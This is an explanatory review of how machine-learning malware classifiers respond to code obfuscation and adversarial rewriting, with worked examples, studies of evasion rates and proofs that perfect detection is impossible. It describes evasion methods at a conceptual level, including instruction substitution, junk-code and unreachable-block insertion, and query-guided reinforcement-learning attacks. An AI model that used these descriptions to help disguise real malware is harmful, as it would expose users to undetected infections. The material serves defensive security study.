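# Robustness of machine-learning malware classifiers to code obfuscation and adversarial transformations

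## What do malware classifiers look at, and what does obfuscation change?

A malware classifier is a program that has learned from examples to distinguish malicious software (malware) from harmless software, or to assign a malicious file to a family of related malware. Antivirus products use such classifiers alongside older methods. Two files can differ in almost every byte and still do the same thing when they run, so malware authors rewrite their files until scanners stop flagging them. A classifier is robust to the extent that its classifications stay the same after such rewriting.

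### Why scanners use learned models

Antivirus scanners have long relied on signatures, which are rules that an analyst writes by hand to match one piece of malware or a small family. Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017) explain in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* that signatures no longer suffice because they seldom match new malware, even when it does the same thing as older malware, and millions of new samples appear every day. Raff and Nicholas (2020) report in *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* that an expert may need about ten hours to work out what one malicious file does. They also report that in a study of 100 million machines, 94% of the applications were unique to a single machine, so a widely used scanner regularly encounters files that no analyst has examined.

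A learned model is meant to generalise to files it has not seen. To train one, researchers collect many files labelled harmful or harmless, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The model learns whatever separates the two groups in that collection, which may have nothing to do with harm. Researchers often took their harmless examples from a fresh installation of Windows. Raff and colleagues report that models trained on such collections learned to recognise files from Microsoft rather than harmless files, and did badly on files from elsewhere.

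The labels are also a weakness, because having experts judge a million files would be too expensive, so dataset builders use the results of antivirus products instead. Anderson and Roth (2018) published *EMBER*, which they believed to be the first large open dataset for detecting Windows malware, with data on 1.1 million files. They labelled a file malicious only if more than 40 antivirus products flagged it, and benign only if none did. They describe the resulting dataset as relatively easy to classify, which makes sense because it leaves out the files that the products disagreed about.

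Malware classifiers are used for detection and for family classification. In detection, the classifier labels a file as malicious or benign, to stop an infection. In family classification, the file is already known or assumed to be malicious, and the classifier identifies which group of related malware it belongs to. One such family is Conficker, which spread in 2008 and 2009 and went through five major revisions. Knowing the family helps analysts attribute an attack and avoid analysing the same malware twice. Family classification is much harder when there are many families to choose from. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a successor to the 2018 dataset, reports that a standard model trained to pick one of 2,358 families was right 67.97% of the time. The model did well on the common families and poorly on the many small ones. An accuracy figure for family classification is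 therefore hard to interpret without the number of families.

### Static analysis, dynamic analysis and the files themselves

Static analysis examines a file without running it. Dynamic analysis observes the program while it runs, usually inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the analyst can reset afterwards. Behaviour is what makes malware malicious, and *A Survey on Malware Detection with Graph Representation Learning* (Bilot, El Madhoun and colleagues, 2023) rates dynamic analysis as the more robust of the two against obfuscation. But it takes far more computing time, and it covers only what happened during the run. A program with *b* either-or branches may have up to $2^b$ paths through it, or about a million for 20 branches, and each run follows one of them. Raff and Nicholas note that malware can detect that it is inside a virtual machine and avoid doing anything malicious.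 It may also need another application that the laboratory machine lacks, or instructions from a server that has since gone offline.

Static analysis takes little compute and covers all the code visible in the file, but it misses code that the program downloads or decrypts later. The three best-known research models, MalConv, EMBER and DREBIN, all use static analysis.

Windows programs use the Portable Executable format. The headers give the processor type, the number of sections and the address where execution begins. The sections hold the machine code, the data, and resources such as icons and menus. An import table lists the functions that the program uses from Windows and other libraries, for instance to open a file. Because the headers point to everything else, one can rearrange the contents in almost any order without changing what the program does, as Raff and colleagues note.

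An Android app is a zip archive. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) describes the two files in it that matter most for detection. The manifest declares the app's components, the hardware it needs and the permissions it requests, such as access to the internet. The classes.dex file holds the compiled code, including calls to Android's own functions and any network addresses written into the program.

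### Six ways to describe a program

Every classifier uses a fixed procedure to turn a program into a representation, a list of numbers or a graph that a learning algorithm can process. The choice of representation greatly affects robustness, because a change to the program can alter the verdict only if it alters the representation.

The simplest approach is to use the raw bytes of the file. MalConv, a neural network that Raff and colleagues introduced, does this without parsing the file format. *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (2018) describes a common version that takes in up to two megabytes, padding shorter files and truncating longer ones. It replaces each byte with eight learned numbers, because byte values such as 65 and 66 are not close in any useful sense; what a byte means depends on whether it is in an instruction, a piece of text or an image. The network then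 goes through the file in about 4,000 windows of 500 bytes and applies 128 learned pattern detectors to each. It keeps only each detector's strongest response anywhere in the file, and a final layer turns those 128 responses into a score.

Raff and colleagues chose to keep only the strongest response because the parts of an executable can move around. MalConv therefore records whether certain local byte patterns occur, but not where or how often, and it ignores everything past the cut-off. Raff and colleagues concede that the network will probably miss connections between distant parts of a file. Later work has tried deeper networks and Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, but *Bytes to Threats* (2026) still names the extreme length of the input as a major challenge.

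Anderson and Roth took the opposite route with EMBER and let people decide in advance what to measure. (The name covers both their dataset and the model that they released with it.) Their code extracts eight groups of features from a Windows file:

- general facts, such as its size and whether it carries a digital signature
- fields from the headers
- the imported functions
- the exported functions
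- the name, size and entropy of each section, where entropy measures how random the bytes look
- a count of how often each of the 256 byte values occurs
- a joint count of byte values and local entropy
- statistics about readable text, such as the number of web addresses

All this becomes a list of 2,351 numbers, which is fed to a model made of boosted decision trees. A decision tree puts a file through a series of yes-or-no tests on its features and outputs a number. Boosting builds many small trees in turn, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. Anderson and Roth used 100 trees.

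EMBER records a lot about how a program's file is structured but almost nothing about the program's logic. No feature records which instructions a function contains or their order. Shuffling a file's bytes leaves its byte-value counts unchanged. Even so, *A Unified Evaluation of Learning-Based Similarity Techniques for Malware Detection* (2026) still draws on the feature set, and Joyce and colleagues have extended it to 2,568 numbers, including 88 that track warnings and errors from parsing malformed files.

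DREBIN is the standard model for Android. Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014), in *Drebin*, collect eight sets of text strings from an app. Four come from the manifest: hardware, permissions, component names and the system events that the app listens for. The other four come from the code: calls to functions that Android guards with a permission, the permissions that those calls actually use, calls that are frequent in malware, and network addresses. In their data this gave about 545,000 possible strings. Each app becomes a list of that many zeros and ones, with a one wherever the string is present. Training attaches a weight $w_s$ to each string $s$, and the score of an app $x$ is a plain sum over the strings it contains:

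$$f(x) = \sum_{s \in x} w_s$$

If the sum exceeds a threshold $t$, DREBIN labels the app as malware. Suppose, with invented numbers, that permission to send text messages has a weight of 0.6, a call that reads the phone's identifier 0.5, and a request for wifi hardware −0.2. An app with all three would score 0.9, so DREBIN would label it as malware if the threshold were 0.7. The verdict is also easy to explain, because one can list the strings that contributed most to the sum.

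DREBIN records only whether a feature is present, not how often a call occurs, what leads up to it, or whether the code around it ever runs. Arp and colleagues acknowledge that a static method cannot rule out obfuscated malware or malware that loads its code later. The feature set still describes ordinary apps fairly well. *Reassessing feature-based Android malware detection in a contemporary context* (2023) extracted it from a newer collection of apps and found it competitive, though behind models that use only calls to Android's functions.

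The remaining three representations are drawn from the code itself. A tool called a disassembler first translates the machine code back into instructions. One can then count the instructions by kind, such as additions, comparisons and jumps. The counts reflect the kind of work a program does, but they omit the values the instructions work on. They also omit the order of the instructions, unless one counts short runs of two or three.

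A control-flow graph records the paths a program can take when it runs. Each node is a block of instructions that always run from first to last, and each edge is a possible jump between blocks, so an if-else statement appears as a fork and a loop as a cycle. The graph alone doesn't record what the blocks compute, but designers can attach further data to each node, as Bilot and colleagues explain. If they attach instruction counts, anything that changes those counts also changes the graph's data.

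A call graph is less detailed still. Each node is a whole function, and each edge means that one function calls another. The graph leaves out everything inside a function except the calls it makes. Here too, designers can attach data to the nodes or leave them nearly bare, as Errica, Iadarola and colleagues (2021) do in *Robust Malware Classification via Deep Graph Networks on Call Graph Topologies*.

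### What obfuscation changes

Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it is harder to analyse but still does the same thing. There are many techniques, and it helps to sort them by how much of the program's structure they change. Errica and colleagues sort them by their effect on the calls between functions.

An intra-procedural transformation changes the code inside a function but not its calls to other functions. For example, one can insert a multiplication whose result is never used, or replace doubling a number with adding it to itself. The function still returns the same result. These edits change the file's bytes, byte counts and instruction counts, and they change the control-flow graph if the new code includes a branch. They don't change the call graph or the permissions in the manifest. Giving variables meaningless names is also an intra-procedural transformation.

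An inter-procedural transformation changes which functions exist or which functions call which. In the same example, a programmer could move the tax calculation into a new function and have the old one call it, which adds a node and an edge to the call graph. A programmer can also merge two functions into one, or insert an intermediate function between a caller and the function it calls.

A packer compresses or encrypts a program's code and wraps it in a new file with a small routine that restores the code when the program runs. A static tool finds that routine and a block of unreadable data. It can't recover the original instructions, control-flow graph or call graph unless someone unpacks the file first, which generally requires some emulation. Packing affects some representations less than others. An Android packer can hide an app's code, but the app must still declare the permissions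 it wants to use, so DREBIN keeps much of the information it takes from the manifest.

Some malware applies such changes to itself. Polymorphic malware produces a different-looking copy each time it spreads, and metamorphic malware may rewrite all of its code as it spreads.

Legitimate developers also pack and obfuscate their code. Raff and Nicholas write that software companies pack their products to keep competitors from reverse-engineering them, to delay piracy, or to make downloads smaller. DexGuard, a commercial Android obfuscator that Demontis and colleagues used in their tests, is meant to protect legitimate apps. A scanner that flagged every packed or obfuscated file would therefore flag a good deal of legitimate software. Antivirus products already produce more false positives on packed files than on others, and because researchers take their labels from those products, some of these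 errors may well end up in the training data.

Programmers apply obfuscation in this sense without reference to any particular classifier. An adversarial transformation is a behaviour-preserving change that an attacker chooses in order to make a classifier err, so the attacker needs a classifier to target. The same change, such as adding a useless multiplication to a function, can be either, depending on how it was chosen.

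### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

A detector usually gives each file a score and flags the file if the score exceeds a threshold that the operator sets. A lower threshold catches more malware but also flags more benign files. The false-positive rate is the share of benign files that the detector flags. Even a low rate can produce many false alarms. At a rate of 1%, a scan of 100,000 benign files produces 1,000 false alarms. If the same machines also hold 100 malicious files and the detector catches 98, more than nine in ten alarms are false.

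The EMBER test set contains 100,000 benign and 100,000 malicious files. With a threshold of 0.871, Anderson and Roth kept their classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1%, or fewer than 100 false alarms. It detected 92.99% of the malware and missed about 7,000 malicious files. When they allowed up to 1,000 false alarms, detection rose to 98.2% and the misses fell to about 1,800. They also trained MalConv for ten days on the files from which the dataset was built, and it detected slightly less malware, 92.2% and 97.3% at the two settings.

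The acceptable false-positive rate depends on how the classifier is used. Arp and colleagues report that DREBIN detects 94% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1%, which they equate to one false alarm per 100 installed apps. That may be tolerable on one phone. But many detection tasks require a rate below 0.1%, according to Joyce and colleagues, and a company scanning millions of files could hardly manage a higher one. A free Adobe tool that used only seven features flagged 53% of the benign files in Anderson and Roth's test set, though they could not tell whether the cause was outdated training data or a biased collection.

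The threshold affects robustness because an attacker only has to lower the malware's score below it to evade detection. In the invented DREBIN example, the app scored 0.9 against a threshold of 0.7, so the attacker had to lower the score by just over 0.2. If the operator had raised the threshold to 0.85 to reduce false alarms, just over 0.05 would have been enough. An evasion rate, the share of originally detected malware that goes undetected after transformation, is therefore hard to interpret without the detector's false-positive rate at the threshold used.

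High average scores are also weak evidence that a classifier can catch files made to evade detection. Joyce and colleagues set aside 6,315 malicious files that had initially gone undetected by every antivirus product on VirusTotal, a website that scans files with about 70 such products. On ordinary test files, their model had a 99.69% chance of scoring a random malicious file above a random benign one. For the set-aside files, the chance was 95.42%, so wrong rankings were about fifteen times as frequent. The paper does not establish how much of this difference is due to obfuscation, and some of the files may have gone undetected because they were new.

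### What an attacker may know

How well someone can aim depends on what they know about the classifier. Demontis and colleagues separate the pieces of knowledge: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the trained weights, and feedback on the classifier's decisions. An attacker can have some without the others, and might know that a scanner uses DREBIN's features, say, without knowing its weights. They then write the attacker's problem as a search:

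$$z^* = \arg\min_{z' \in \Omega(z)} \hat{f}(\Phi(z'))$$

Here $z$ is the original malware and $\Omega(z)$ is the set of changed versions the attacker can make. $\Phi$ turns a program into the numbers the model takes as input, and $\hat{f}$ is the attacker's best estimate of the scoring function. The attacker looks for the version with the lowest estimated score.

An attacker who has the whole model, which researchers often call the white-box setting, can calculate the estimate exactly. For a linear model like DREBIN, the attacker can see from the weights that removing the call that reads the phone's identifier would lower the score in the example from 0.9 to 0.4. The malware may not work without that call, so $\Omega(z)$ must exclude versions that don't work. The white-box setting is the hardest test of a defence, but it is also the one a real attacker is least likely to have.

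An attacker who can only submit files and receive scores has to work by trial and error, changing the file, resubmitting it, and keeping the change if the score drops. This takes many submissions, but the attacker can learn from each score. An attacker who receives only verdicts learns much less, because a change that brings the file almost to the threshold gets the same "malicious" verdict as one that has no effect. VirusTotal reports give this more limited feedback, with a verdict and a malware name from each product.

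An attacker with no access to the classifier can still obfuscate blindly, a situation Demontis and colleagues simulated with DexGuard. Alternatively, the attacker can train a substitute model on collected malware and harmless programs and use it to work out the changes, hoping that the real classifier has learned similar weights.

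## Why can rewriting the inside of a function change the verdict?

A static classifier works from the form of a program's code, and code that does one thing can take many forms. In the notation of the attacker's search, $\Phi$ turns a program $z$ into the numbers that the model takes as input. If $z$ is rewritten as $z'$ with the same behaviour, the verdict can change only if $\Phi(z') \neq \Phi(z)$, and whether it does depends on the weights the model learned. Training doesn't specify which differences between files matter to behaviour, so those weights may reflect patterns left by a compiler as much as anything harmful.

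The same program can take far too many forms to collect them all for training. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, described a virus that inserts random statements between its necessary ones each time it copies itself, and noted that the number of possible variations is very large. Even without insertions, a program with 30 places where either of two equivalent instructions will do has $2^{30}$ versions, or about a billion.

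### A ten-instruction example

Suppose a harmless function with ten instructions adds up the prices in a shopping basket and calls another function to print the total. Two are "xor" instructions that set registers (small storage slots inside the processor) to zero before the adding starts. An xor compares two numbers bit by bit and gives a one wherever they differ, so combining a register with itself always gives zero. The other eight instructions load, add and compare numbers, jump back to repeat the loop, call the printing function and return.

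Now suppose that a classifier looks only at the shares of two kinds of instruction, xor and "sub" (subtract), and treats a score above zero as malicious:

$$s = 10\,p_{\text{xor}} - 5\,p_{\text{sub}} - 1$$

The weights are invented, but training could produce something like them if the malware in a collection happened to use more xor instructions and the benign files used more subtractions. The function has an xor share of 0.2 and no subtractions, so it scores $2 - 0 - 1 = +1$ and the classifier raises a false alarm.

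Subtracting a register from itself also gives zero. If a programmer replaces both xor instructions with subtractions, the score becomes $0 - 1 - 1 = -2$ and the alarm disappears. The function still computes the same total and makes the same call to the printing function. Replacing only one xor would also remove the alarm, because the score would be $-0.5$. The score would change in the same way if the function were malicious.

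Adding ten instructions that do nothing would also change the verdict, because it would halve the xor share and bring the score to exactly zero, which no longer counts as malicious. But this takes ten edits instead of one, and someone who knew the weights would see at once that a single substitution is enough. Real classifiers use many more features, so a single edit usually moves the score much less, but real programs also offer many more places to edit.

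### Which changes affect which representations

*Semantic-preserving Reinforcement Learning Attack Against Graph Neural Networks for Malware Detection* (Zhang, Liu and Choi, 2020) lists several standard ways of rewriting code. Substitution replaces an instruction with an equivalent one, which works only in some places. An xor that scrambles data, for example, can't simply become a subtraction. Reordering changes the sequence of instructions that don't depend on each other. Junk code insertion adds code that has no effect on the result. Renaming in machine code means using a different register for the same purpose. Another method alters the branching, for instance by adding a test that always has the same outcome.

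The table shows how each change affects five representations, assuming that the disassembler recovers the code correctly, that the junk code contains no branches or calls, and that the control-flow graph has instruction counts attached to its blocks.

| Change | Raw bytes | Instruction counts | Instruction sequences | Control-flow graph | Call graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | change | change | change | same shape, new counts in the blocks | same |
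| Reordering within a block | change | same | change | same | same |
| Junk code | change | change | change | same shape, new counts in the blocks | same |
| Altered branching | change | change | change | new shape | same |
| Renaming registers | change | same | same, unless they include register names | same | same |

Small differences in how a transformation is done can change an entry in the table. Reordering code by moving whole blocks and linking them with extra jumps also changes the instruction counts and may change the control-flow graph. Renaming matters more on Android, because DREBIN's features include the names of an app's components. The call graph stays the same in every row, which is why some researchers classify by the call graph alone.

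A rewrite can change the representation without changing the verdict. MalConv keeps only the strongest response of each pattern detector, so editing bytes that didn't produce any of those responses has no effect unless the new bytes trigger a stronger one. In the toy classifier, replacing an addition with an equivalent instruction other than xor or sub would not change the score.

The assumption about the disassembler is a strong one, because disassemblers make mistakes even on ordinary programs. Processors can jump to addresses computed at run time, and data can sit in the middle of code. Obfuscation can make these mistakes much worse. Kruegel, Robertson and colleagues report in *Static Disassembly of Obfuscated Binaries* that some techniques keep the best disassemblers from correctly translating a substantial fraction of a program. The classifier then never receives the graph that the two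 graph columns describe. A packer has a similar effect because it hides the code altogether.

### Rewriting without a target

Metamorphic malware automatically makes substitutions like the one in the example. Redondo and Ríos Insua (2019), in *Protecting from Malware Obfuscation Attacks through Adversarial Risk Analysis*, measured how this affects a simple classifier. They used an open-source engine that disassembles a program, looks for six kinds of instruction, including xor and sub, and replaces some of the ones it finds with equivalents. The engine has no access to any classifier, so its changes are plain obfuscation.

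They described each program by 1,068 static features and twelve features from a two-minute run in a virtual machine. Of the static features, 794 concern calls to library functions and 94 concern the kinds of instruction. Their Naive Bayes classifier estimates from the training files how common each feature is among malicious and benign programs, then combines the estimates as if the features were independent. With 542 malicious files from VirusTotal and 542 benign ones, it was right 86% of the time on average over 1,000 random repetitions.

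Redondo and Ríos Insua then trained the classifier on unmodified files and tested it on equal numbers of rewritten malware and benign files. Accuracy fell by about 31%, but they don't state whether this means percentage points or a relative fall. Starting from 86%, accuracy would drop to 55% if it means points and about 59% if it means a relative fall. Guessing would score 50%. Only the malware had been through the engine, so results on the benign files should not have changed, and the whole loss should come from missed malware. Since malware made up half the test set, the share of it detected fell by between 53 and 62 points.

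That is a large effect for an engine that targets six kinds of instruction. The features from running the program seem to have been too few to make up for it. In a separate test, the researchers put 3,000 binaries through the engine to count the features that changed. They also put one binary through it 100 times. Some of its instruction counts settled after about 13 rounds, but others, including those of xor and sub, were still changing after 100, so repeated rewriting doesn't lead to one final form that a defender could add to the training set.

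I would not read the 31% as an estimate for classifiers in general, and the baseline is the main reason.

The benign files all came from the Program Files folders of clean Windows 7 and 8 installations, and the classifier flagged 21% of them before any rewriting. Naive Bayes is also very vulnerable to this kind of change, because one substitution can alter several features and the model counts each as separate evidence. Redondo and Ríos Insua infer from the engine's purpose that the rewritten malware still worked, but they report no test of this.

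The researchers found that the classifier performed better when it recorded only whether a feature was present, not how often it occurred. They attributed this to the model's assumptions. There may also be a simpler reason. In a program with thousands of instructions, replacing some of the xor instructions lowers their count but usually leaves at least one, so the feature is still recorded as present.

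### Choosing the insertions

An attacker who gets feedback from the classifier can do much better than an engine that rewrites code without feedback. Zhang and colleagues tested this on control-flow graphs from 8,000 Windows programs, half of them malicious. They annotated each block with the number of instructions of each kind and trained two graph neural networks, a basic GCN and a more elaborate DGCNN. Both classified 93.61% of the validation files correctly.

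A graph neural network updates the numbers attached to each block in layers:

$$H_{l+1} = \sigma(\widetilde{D}^{-1}\widetilde{A}H_lW)$$

$H_l$ has one row of numbers per block. $\widetilde{A}$ records the connections between blocks, including one from each block to itself, and $\widetilde{D}^{-1}$ turns sums over connected blocks into averages. $W$ holds the learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function. Each layer mixes a block's numbers with those of its neighbours, so after four layers, an instruction inserted in one block can affect the numbers of blocks up to four connections away.

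The attack adds do-nothing instructions to blocks without changing the edges between them. Zhang and colleagues prepared 28 such additions, some of which are pairs where one instruction undoes the other. They capped the insertions at 5% and allowed at most 30 queries per file. In their main method, SRL, a reinforcement-learning agent picks an addition and the blocks to put it in, and the classifier returns a probability. The agent gets a reward of one if the file now looks more benign and zero otherwise, and over many files it learns which choices are rewarded.

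They compared the agent with three simpler methods. The percentages are the shares of malicious graphs that evaded each classifier.

| How the method chooses insertions | GCN | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 45.58% | 72.25% |
| At random, keeping only those that improve the score | 97.27% | 96.74% |
| From the gradients of a substitute model | 41.22% | 83.08% |
| With the trained agent (SRL) | 100% | 100% |

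Most of the gain comes from having access to the classifier's score. An attacker who makes random insertions and keeps only the helpful ones gets past both classifiers more than 96% of the time. The agent's main advantage is that it inserts less, about 0.2% on average, which is less than two-fifths of what the trial-and-error method needed. But training it takes many queries beyond the 30 per file, and Zhang and colleagues checked its progress at intervals of 10,000. When they retrained the classifiers on some of the altered graphs, SRL's success fell to 27.22% on GCN but only to 85.74% on DGCNN.

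How often the altered program evades detection depends heavily on which instruction is added. In tests that inserted a single kind of instruction at random, the most effective one reported evaded DGCNN 96.04% of the time and the least effective 1.23%. Neither instruction does anything when the program runs, so the difference comes from what the network had learned to associate with each.

SRL's 100% result, however, is for altered graphs, and Zhang and colleagues do not report running any rebuilt program. Inserting instructions into a real program is harder than increasing a count. An addition followed by the matching subtraction restores the register, but it overwrites the processor's record of the last comparison, which can send the program down a different path if the pair is in the wrong place. Longer code also shifts everything behind it, and every jump to a shifted instruction needs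 a new address. Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007), in *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection*, built a tool that makes such corrections in finished programs. It rewrote 774 Linux applications, of which eleven crashed, so turning an altered graph into a working program looks feasible.

Another restriction, described by Zapzalka, Salem and Mohaisen in *Semantics-Preserving Node Injection Attacks Against GNN-based ACFG Malware Classifiers*, is that an attacker can add harmless instructions to code that runs but can't simply remove existing ones. Their attack gets around this by adding blocks that never run, which can contain anything. Each new block has edges leading into the original code, but no edges lead from the original code to the block. The network still mixes the block's numbers into those of its neighbours. On a DGCNN trained on Linux programs, the attack reached 94.83% evasion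 with additions averaging 2.49% of the instructions. A slightly modified version of Zhang and colleagues' gradient method reached 79.50% with 2.78%.

Zapzalka and colleagues, who also worked on graphs, suggest that before classifying a graph, a defender could delete every block that no execution path reaches. They note that this could also delete useful code if the tool that extracts the graph missed some real jumps.

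### What no detector can do

Even a better analysis can't always recover what a rewritten program does. Cohen proved that no procedure can identify viruses without error from their appearance. Suppose a procedure $D$ could correctly determine, for any program, whether it infects other programs. One could then write a program that applies $D$ to itself, infects others if $D$ returns "not a virus", and does nothing if $D$ returns "virus". Either result is wrong, so $D$ can't exist. Problems that no algorithm can solve in every case are called undecidable. *An Abstract Theory of Computer Viruses* (Adleman, 1988) gave a more rigorous proof.

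Cohen's other proof, which bears more directly on rewriting, shows that no $D$ can always determine whether two programs are equivalent. For any $D$, one could write two programs that both run $D$ on the pair, print different things if $D$ finds them equivalent, and otherwise behave identically. $D$ is again wrong either way. Therefore, no $\Phi$ can give two programs the same output exactly when they behave the same, because comparing its outputs would determine whether the programs are equivalent.

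These proofs rule out a perfect detector, but they don't establish how often an imperfect one, such as a classifier with false positives, must err. Undecidability also doesn't explain the failures above. The toy classifier failed only because it didn't count xor and sub as the same operation when they clear a register, which a tool can easily do. Cohen wrote that a suitable scheme can detect any particular virus, and a suitable virus can get around any particular scheme. He suggested accepting some false alarms and some misses in order to catch many viruses. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, likewise concludes that the goal should be methods that work well in practice.

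Moser and colleagues came closer to a practical limit. They replaced fixed numbers in a program, such as the addresses of jumps, with calculations that always give the same number but are hard to work out without running them. One version uses 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a long list of conditions, each involving three variables. The program fills in random values and checks the conditions, which Moser and colleagues chose so that no assignment can satisfy them all, and the result is therefore always the same. On average the program checks fewer than seven conditions before it finds one that fails. To be certain of the result, a static tool has to show that every assignment fails, and no known algorithm can do this quickly in all cases.

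They tested the approach on three worms and checked that the rewritten worms still worked. Four commercial scanners had detected all three originals, but two of them missed every rewritten worm and the other two missed one each. A research detector also missed all three, although it could cope with renaming and junk code. It searched for programs that copy their own file, but the disguised jumps and calls caused so many disassembly errors that it could no longer find the relevant library calls. None of these detectors was a learned classifier, but a classifier that relies on the same disassembler would receive the same faulty graph.

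A defender could treat such disguises as suspicious, since the rewritten code contains many return instructions and no ordinary calls. Moser and colleagues warn that this would also flag legitimate obfuscated software. They recommend adding dynamic analysis, because most of these disguises stop working once the code runs. But Cohen argued that error-free detection by behaviour is undecidable too, and Cavallaro, Saxena and Sekar report in *On the Limits of Information Flow Techniques for Malware Analysis and Containment* that tracking data through a running program works well for catching attacks on benign software but faces several difficulties when the program itself may be malicious.

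## Does classifying by the call graph solve the problem?

The call graph stayed the same under every rewrite in the table above. A classifier that uses only the call graph should classify a program the same way before and after any of them, as long as the disassembler recovers the graph correctly. Errica and colleagues built such a classifier for Android, and it classified rewritten apps almost perfectly. But an attacker can also change the call graph, and attacks that do so have evaded most of the graph-based detectors researchers have tried them on.

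### Reducing an app to its calls

Errica and colleagues decompile each app and extract the call graph of its methods (Java's term for functions). They discard names, instructions, permissions and text. They also discard calls to Android's own functions and to outside libraries, so only calls among the app's own methods remain. They label each node only with its out-degree, the number of these remaining calls that the method makes.

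The average app in their collection has 5,069 methods but only 3,267 calls between them. A graph with $n$ methods and $m$ calls has at least $n - m$ disconnected pieces, so the average app's graph has at least 1,800.

Without the library calls, the graph contains almost no direct evidence of what an app does. An app that sends text messages to a premium number and an app that saves shopping lists could in principle have the same graph. The graph still shows how the programmers divided the work among methods. The approach can still work for family classification, because members of a malware family tend to share code and therefore much of this structure.

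### How the Contextual Graph Markov Model works

Call graphs vary in size and their nodes have no fixed order, so an ordinary classifier can't take them as input. *Contextual Graph Markov Model* (Bacciu, Errica and Micheli, 2018) introduced CGMM, a model that turns graphs into fixed-length lists of numbers. CGMM sorts nodes into a small number of hidden states, which are categories it learns from the graphs without labels. Errica and colleagues used 20 states.

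The model has several layers. In the first, a method's state depends only on its out-degree. Each state has a bell curve over out-degrees, so one might cover methods that make no calls and another methods that make about five. The model gives each method a probability for every state.

From the second layer on, a method's state also depends on its callers' states in the previous layer. Suppose a main method calls A and B, and A calls C. Neither B nor C calls anything, so the first layer gives them the same state. In the second layer they can get different states, because B's caller makes two calls and C's caller makes one.

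For a method $u$ with callers $N_u$, the probability of state $i$ in layer $\ell$, before the model considers the method's own out-degree, is

$$P(Q_u=i \mid q^{\ell-1}_{N_u}) \approx \frac{1}{|N_u|}\sum_{v \in N_u}\sum_{j=1}^{C} P(Q=i \mid q=j)\,q^{\ell-1}_v(j)$$

Here $q^{\ell-1}_v(j)$ is the probability that caller $v$ was in state $j$ in the previous layer, $C$ is the number of states, and $P(Q=i \mid q=j)$ is the learned probability that a method is in state $i$ given a caller in state $j$. The formula averages over the callers, so their order doesn't matter.

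In an invented example with two states, a method has two callers whose probabilities of being in state 1 are 0.9 and 0.5, which average 0.7. If the learned probabilities of moving to state 1 are 0.2 from state 1 and 0.6 from state 2, the method's probability of being in state 1 is $0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.32$. The model then updates this probability using the method's out-degree $x_u$. If that out-degree is five times as likely in state 1 as in state 2, the probability rises to 0.70.

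Training fits one layer at a time. It looks for the parameters that make the observed out-degrees most probable:

$$\prod_{u}\sum_{i=1}^{C} P(x_u \mid Q_u=i)\,P(Q_u=i \mid q^{\ell-1}_{N_u})$$

Each layer is trained by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating every node's state from the current parameters and re-estimating the parameters from those states. The states are then frozen and used as input to the next layer. This avoids a circular dependence when two methods call each other, because each method's state depends only on states from the previous layer. Every further layer extends the range by one call, so with ten layers a method's state can reflect callers up to nine calls away. The computation required grows only in proportion to the number of edges, according to *Bayesian Deep Learning for Graphs* (2022), a thesis that builds on the model.

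At the end, CGMM sums or averages the state probabilities over all methods in each layer and joins the results into one list. With 20 states and ten layers, the simplest version of this list has 200 numbers. A small neural network then learns to assign the lists to classes, which is the first step that uses the labels.

### Accuracy on unmodified apps

Errica and colleagues collected 5,669 apps in eight classes, made up of 1,762 benign apps and seven malware families ranging from 30 apps (Mecor) to 1,040 (Dowgin). They trained on 80% of the apps, used 10% to choose the settings, and tested on the remaining 10%. Test accuracy averaged 96.4% over three runs. A baseline that used the same out-degrees but ignored the edges reached 56.7%, and always answering "benign" would have scored about 31%. So most of the useful information is in how the calls connect.

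The system would be much less impressive as a detector, because it classified only 93% of the benign test apps as benign. The resulting false-positive rate of about 7% is far above the limit for many detection tasks. The perfect scores on the two smallest families also rest on very few apps, since a tenth of Mecor is only three apps.

The apps may also have been too similar. Much Android malware is repackaged: someone changes an app's icon or name and uploads it again. These copies have identical call graphs, so if one is in the training set and another in the test set, the classifier only has to recognise a graph it has already processed. The insensitivity to small edits that helps against obfuscation therefore also makes the test easier when apps are split at random. *Better Call Graphs* (Hossain, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 40% of the apps in two common datasets were duplicates,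 as were 51% of a 100,000-app sample from a third. Graphs counted as duplicates if six properties, such as the numbers of nodes and edges, matched exactly. After the duplicates were removed from the first two datasets, every method tested scored lower.

They then built a dataset of 10,057 unique apps, mostly from 2021 onward, and the best macro-F1 on its 26 types was 18.8%. Macro-F1 combines precision (the share of files put in a class that belong there) with recall (the share of a class's files that are found) and gives every class equal weight. The score is low partly because of the labels. Some types have fewer than ten apps, and others, such as "adware++trojan", exist only because antivirus products were evenly split between two names. Accuracy was 77.1%, compared with 59.5% for labelling every app benign. Errica and colleagues don't report removing duplicates either, so 96.4% may well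 be too optimistic for new malware, although Hossain and colleagues didn't test CGMM or the collection it was tested on.

### What the obfuscation test measures

The argument for robustness does not depend on any of these accuracy figures. It rests on the earlier point that a rewrite can change the verdict only if it changes the features that $\Phi$ extracts. For a transformation $T$ of a program $z$,

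$$\Phi(T(z)) = \Phi(z) \;\Rightarrow\; f(\Phi(T(z))) = f(\Phi(z)) \quad \text{for every classifier } f$$

The result guarantees that the verdict stays the same, even when it is wrong. It does not depend on CGMM and would hold equally for a decision tree, or for a useless classifier that puts every app in the Airpush family.

The classifier's robustness then depends on whether obfuscation leaves the extracted graph unchanged. Errica and colleagues argue that it does for many intra-procedural techniques, and they tested two, code reordering and junk code insertion. They could obfuscate only 261 of the 391 malicious apps in the test set, partly because some of the rewritten code didn't compile. The classifier got all but one of the 261 right (99.6%).

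That figure is better evidence about the extractor than about the model. If the graphs were unchanged, the accuracy had to equal the accuracy on the same 261 apps before obfuscation, which Errica and colleagues don't report. Comparing each app's graph before and after obfuscation would have been a more direct test. It needs no classifier and would also have shown any differences that didn't affect the classification.

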